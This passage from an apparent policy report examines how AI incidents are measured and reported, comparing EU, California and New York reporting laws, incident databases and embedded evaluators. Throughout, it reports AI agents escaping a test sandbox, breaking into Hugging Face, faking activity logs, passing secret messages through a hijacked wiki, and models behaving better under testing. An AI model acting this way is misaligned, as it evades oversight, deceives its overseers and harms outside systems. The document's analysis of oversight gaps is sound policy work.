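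AI monitoring also has no agreed unit of exposure, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. Suppose a provider finds 20 serious unauthorised actions by its agents in one month and 30 in the next. If the agents ran for the same number of hours in both months but completed twice as many tasks in the second, the rate rose by half per hour and fell by a quarter per task.

| | First month | Second month |
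|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 20 | 30 |
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Hours of work by agents | 1 million | 1 million |
| Actions per million sessions | 2 | 1.5 |
| Actions per million agent hours | 20 | 30 |

The service has become safer per session but more dangerous per agent hour. Agent hours are the more convincing measure here because a short chat gives a model little chance to take an unauthorised action. The number of conversations would be a better denominator for flattery, and perhaps the number of active accounts for attacks by customers. A provider should choose the unit before it sees the results and keep using it, because otherwise it can pick whichever unit makes the results look best.

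Counting the harm is even harder. A damaged car stays at the scene with its sensor records, but the victim of a phishing email cannot tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. Hugging Face announced the break-in by OpenAI's agents before it knew who was responsible. A low number of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Few people try to defeat medical software or driverless cars, either. New scanners may cause errors in an X-ray model, but people who write jailbreaks study the AI system they are attacking and change their approach after each repair. A test of guardrails against jailbreaks that was adequate when a regulator approved the plan could be out of date within weeks.

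### Where a change plan could work

Some AI systems are narrow enough for a plan like the FDA's. A program that reads totals from invoices or sorts patients' letters by department has one task and gives answers that staff can check. An agent that issues refunds could also qualify if the payment system caps each refund and people can review a sample of its decisions. In each case, the company can say in advance what it will change and which results would stop a release.

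A safety classifier is a particularly good candidate for such a plan. It has a fixed job, its developer knows how much traffic it checks, and its false alarms and misses can both be measured as rates. A plan for Fable's biology filter could have allowed retraining on revised rules for the same kinds of dangerous request. The protocol would have required the retrained filter to raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic and to catch at least as large a share of planted dangerous requests, including new jailbreaks. Limits on both error rates would also have made it harder for Anthropic to publish only the fall in fallbacks, as it did in August. The planted requests would have to stay secret, or attackers could practise on them.

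A regulator could try to extend the idea to whole models. The developer would state limits for dangerous abilities, deception and unauthorised actions, and updates that stayed within those limits would not need a new review. This would also give developers a reason to write down their limits before they see the scores and feel pressure to launch. OpenAI did something similar voluntarily when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in two evaluations.

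The main objection is that nobody can describe in advance everything that retraining a general model will change. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, would have passed under any plan that lacked a test for flattery. Models that recognise a test may also behave better in it than in use, a problem X-ray software does not have. A developer that set its own limits could make them so loose that every update passed. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, but no US agency approves general-purpose models in this way.

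A more modest version would apply the plan to each narrow product, not to the general model beneath it. A company with a tool that summarises patients' records would test it on a fixed version of the model and repeat the tests before moving to a new one. This avoids the problem of open-ended use, but only if the model's provider keeps old versions available and gives notice of other changes. A safety filter can also alter the product without any change to the model. A medical tool that had passed every test with Fable could have given users answers from Opus 4.8 because of Fable's first biology filter.

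## Legal duties to report incidents, and outside checks

A few laws require AI developers to report serious incidents to a government. The EU's AI Act has required this for the most powerful models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three are hard to apply to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, and most of the activity came from a model that no customer had used.

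### What the laws require

The AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

The provider of a high-risk system must collect data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider must also report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within two days in some urgent cases. These duties apply to almost no systems yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for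 uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amending text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to produce a template for monitoring plans. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a hiring system on sale before the new date is exempt unless its provider substantially modifies it, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

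The delay did not affect general-purpose models. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

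The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the exact deadlines. Companies that sign it have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). Filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), so companies have one less reason to withhold it.

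SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if they believe someone is in imminent danger of death or injury, CalMatters (2025) reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

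- Someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, steals them or alters them, and a person dies or is injured.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.

The statute also includes a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

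California exempts the reports from public-records requests and publishes only an anonymised annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model, normally every three months, according to the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

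New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state had amended the act to bring it closer to California's SB 53, cutting the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Among other things, a report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance research firm. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

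| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What counts | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Critical safety incidents, on California's model |
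| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5 or 15 days in the cases above under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Published? | No, though the Commission may confirm that it has a report | Anonymised annual summary | Annual report by the new office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

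The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, hundreds of times the most California could charge for one violation. A large developer could treat a $1 million fine as an ordinary cost, so the American laws probably depend more on the bad publicity a fine would bring.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

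Only the fourth category might have applied. OpenAI's agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The law's wording is slightly narrower. It excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack. Even if the exclusion did not apply, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the faked logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law leaves that judgement initially to the developer, which has strong reasons to be cautious about reaching that conclusion.

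New York's law was not in force. Its definition follows California's, so it would probably have led to the same result, and the shorter deadline would have made no difference.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act's reporting rules cover the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) points out that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that the provider of one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a duty to report because that model was already on sale in Europe.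 Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

The argument about Sol seems the strongest for this case, provided that a break-in of this size counts as serious harm, as the code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches suggests. However, the duty then depends on which models OpenAI happened to use in the test. If it had used only the unreleased model, the same attack might not have been reportable. Even with both models involved, investigators might have to work out which of about 700 agents did what before they could say whether Sol caused the harm, and that could easily take longer than five days.

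OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months in spring 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to each other. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, published on 7 September, quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had reported this incident. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that it had not. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right because the reports are confidential.

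The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* identifies another gap. No deadline in the code clearly applied, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. Their behaviour was still an important warning, since other agents used a message board in the same way to organise the attack on Hugging Face.

Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed nothing about RubyGems, a public software repository that its agents used in May. Outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

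Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office has since asked both companies for more information about their summer incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests.

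### When the clock starts

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. If all three laws had applied, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July, the code's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have brought the news out sooner. Most of the delay came in the eight weeks between the first internal warning and 20 July, and a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that period.

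It would be better to base the reporting duty on what the agent did than on how much harm followed. A law could require a report whenever a developer confirms that an agent has reached an outside system without permission, whether during a test or in use by a customer. OpenAI's staff noticed agents on the internet without permission around 26 May. With a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack. A state office might not have known what to do with the report, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and what the company was doing about it.

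One objection to a broad reporting duty is that officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports may miss the important one. California's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover all the security breaches at AI companies. The crash-reporting order for driverless cars handles the volume by requiring prompt reports of serious crashes and a monthly list of the rest. Under a similar rule for AI, a false tip on a police website could go on the monthly list, while a break-in would have to be reported within days.

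OpenAI's leaders fought SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have required annual outside audits, but after the attack they called for SB 53 to be stronger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the case shows the need for better information-sharing requirements.

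### What public databases record

Governments keep the reports confidential, so researchers who want to count AI incidents mostly use public databases. One entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1604*, covers the Hugging Face attack. A human editor grouped 12 reports under it, eight from news outlets, three from the two companies and one from outside researchers. The entry also gives a timeline and lists the organisations harmed and the AI systems allegedly involved.

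The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories. Four of its entries concern the attack. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) dates from 21 July, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* followed a week later. *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* followed in August, when the company paused some of its work. In September, *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* combined the attack with the wiki case, so counting entries would give four incidents when there were two.

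The automatic labels can also be wrong. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although Claude was breaking into companies' systems.

Databases that rely on news coverage have a more basic problem, because journalists prefer dramatic events. Suppose 10 break-ins by AI agents and 1,000 harmful errors in medical advice happen in a year. If the press covers 90% of the break-ins and 1% of the errors, a database will show 9 break-ins and 10 errors. The two will seem about equally common, although the errors are 100 times as frequent. If editors then become more interested in AI and cover 2% of the errors, the recorded number of errors will double even if the models' behavior hasn't changed.

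News coverage also penalises companies that disclose their mistakes. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. By September, Meta had disclosed an incident too. A company with no entries may have had incidents it didn't disclose, or may not have looked for any. These databases are useful for learning how systems fail, but this uneven disclosure makes them a poor way to compare companies or measure trends.

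### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see incidents that never reach a regulator or a newspaper, if the company lets them. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a company's terms can limit what evaluators examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators could describe the agents' behaviour in detail, but they had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded.

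Both companies have since given evaluators longer-term access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Other evaluators at Anthropic see less and have less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

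Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the federal officials who work full-time inside the largest US banks. The comparison holds for daily access, but the law guarantees the examiners' access. A bank cannot refuse to show them its records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
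| Basis for access | Agreement with the company | Agreement with the company | Law |
| What they can examine | Much of what an employee can | Questions within an agreed scope | The bank's records and operations |
| What the public sees | Their reports, with narrow redactions | Their reports, with redactions and possible delays | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
| Can they force a change? | No | No | Yes, through their agency |

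Unlike the examiners, METR can tell the public what it finds, an advantage that matters more when no regulator is waiting to act on the findings. But an evaluator knows that a company it embarrasses can decline to renew their agreement. METR also works inside both companies, so anything it tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for outside checks. At the first, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors examine a particular system in a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and assess the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not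 yet feasible and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

METR's new access at Anthropic probably comes close to the second level. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Findings would expire once a company had changed its systems enough to make them unreliable. (Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits, but that does not make the safeguards any less sensible.)

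In the EU, the July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office inspection powers over AI products built on the provider's own general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order the company to give access to the system. They can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses an ordered inspection. But they can enter only premises inside the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in California, so officials would have to inspect much of that work remotely.

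### Bills before the US Congress

No federal law gives American officials comparable access, but Congress has several proposals. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, with a system of evaluations and the power to block dangerous models. In June the department had to use an export rule to get Fable 5 withdrawn.

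Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, making it the closest of the three proposals to bank examination. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could find it harder to justify blocking a model.

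None of these bills is likely to change anything soon. Bills that have not become law lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would then take another 18 months to start.

Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. An evaluator working inside the company in May might have learned about the agents' message board when the staff did. An evaluator with an examiner's legal powers could also have pressed for an order to stop the tests.
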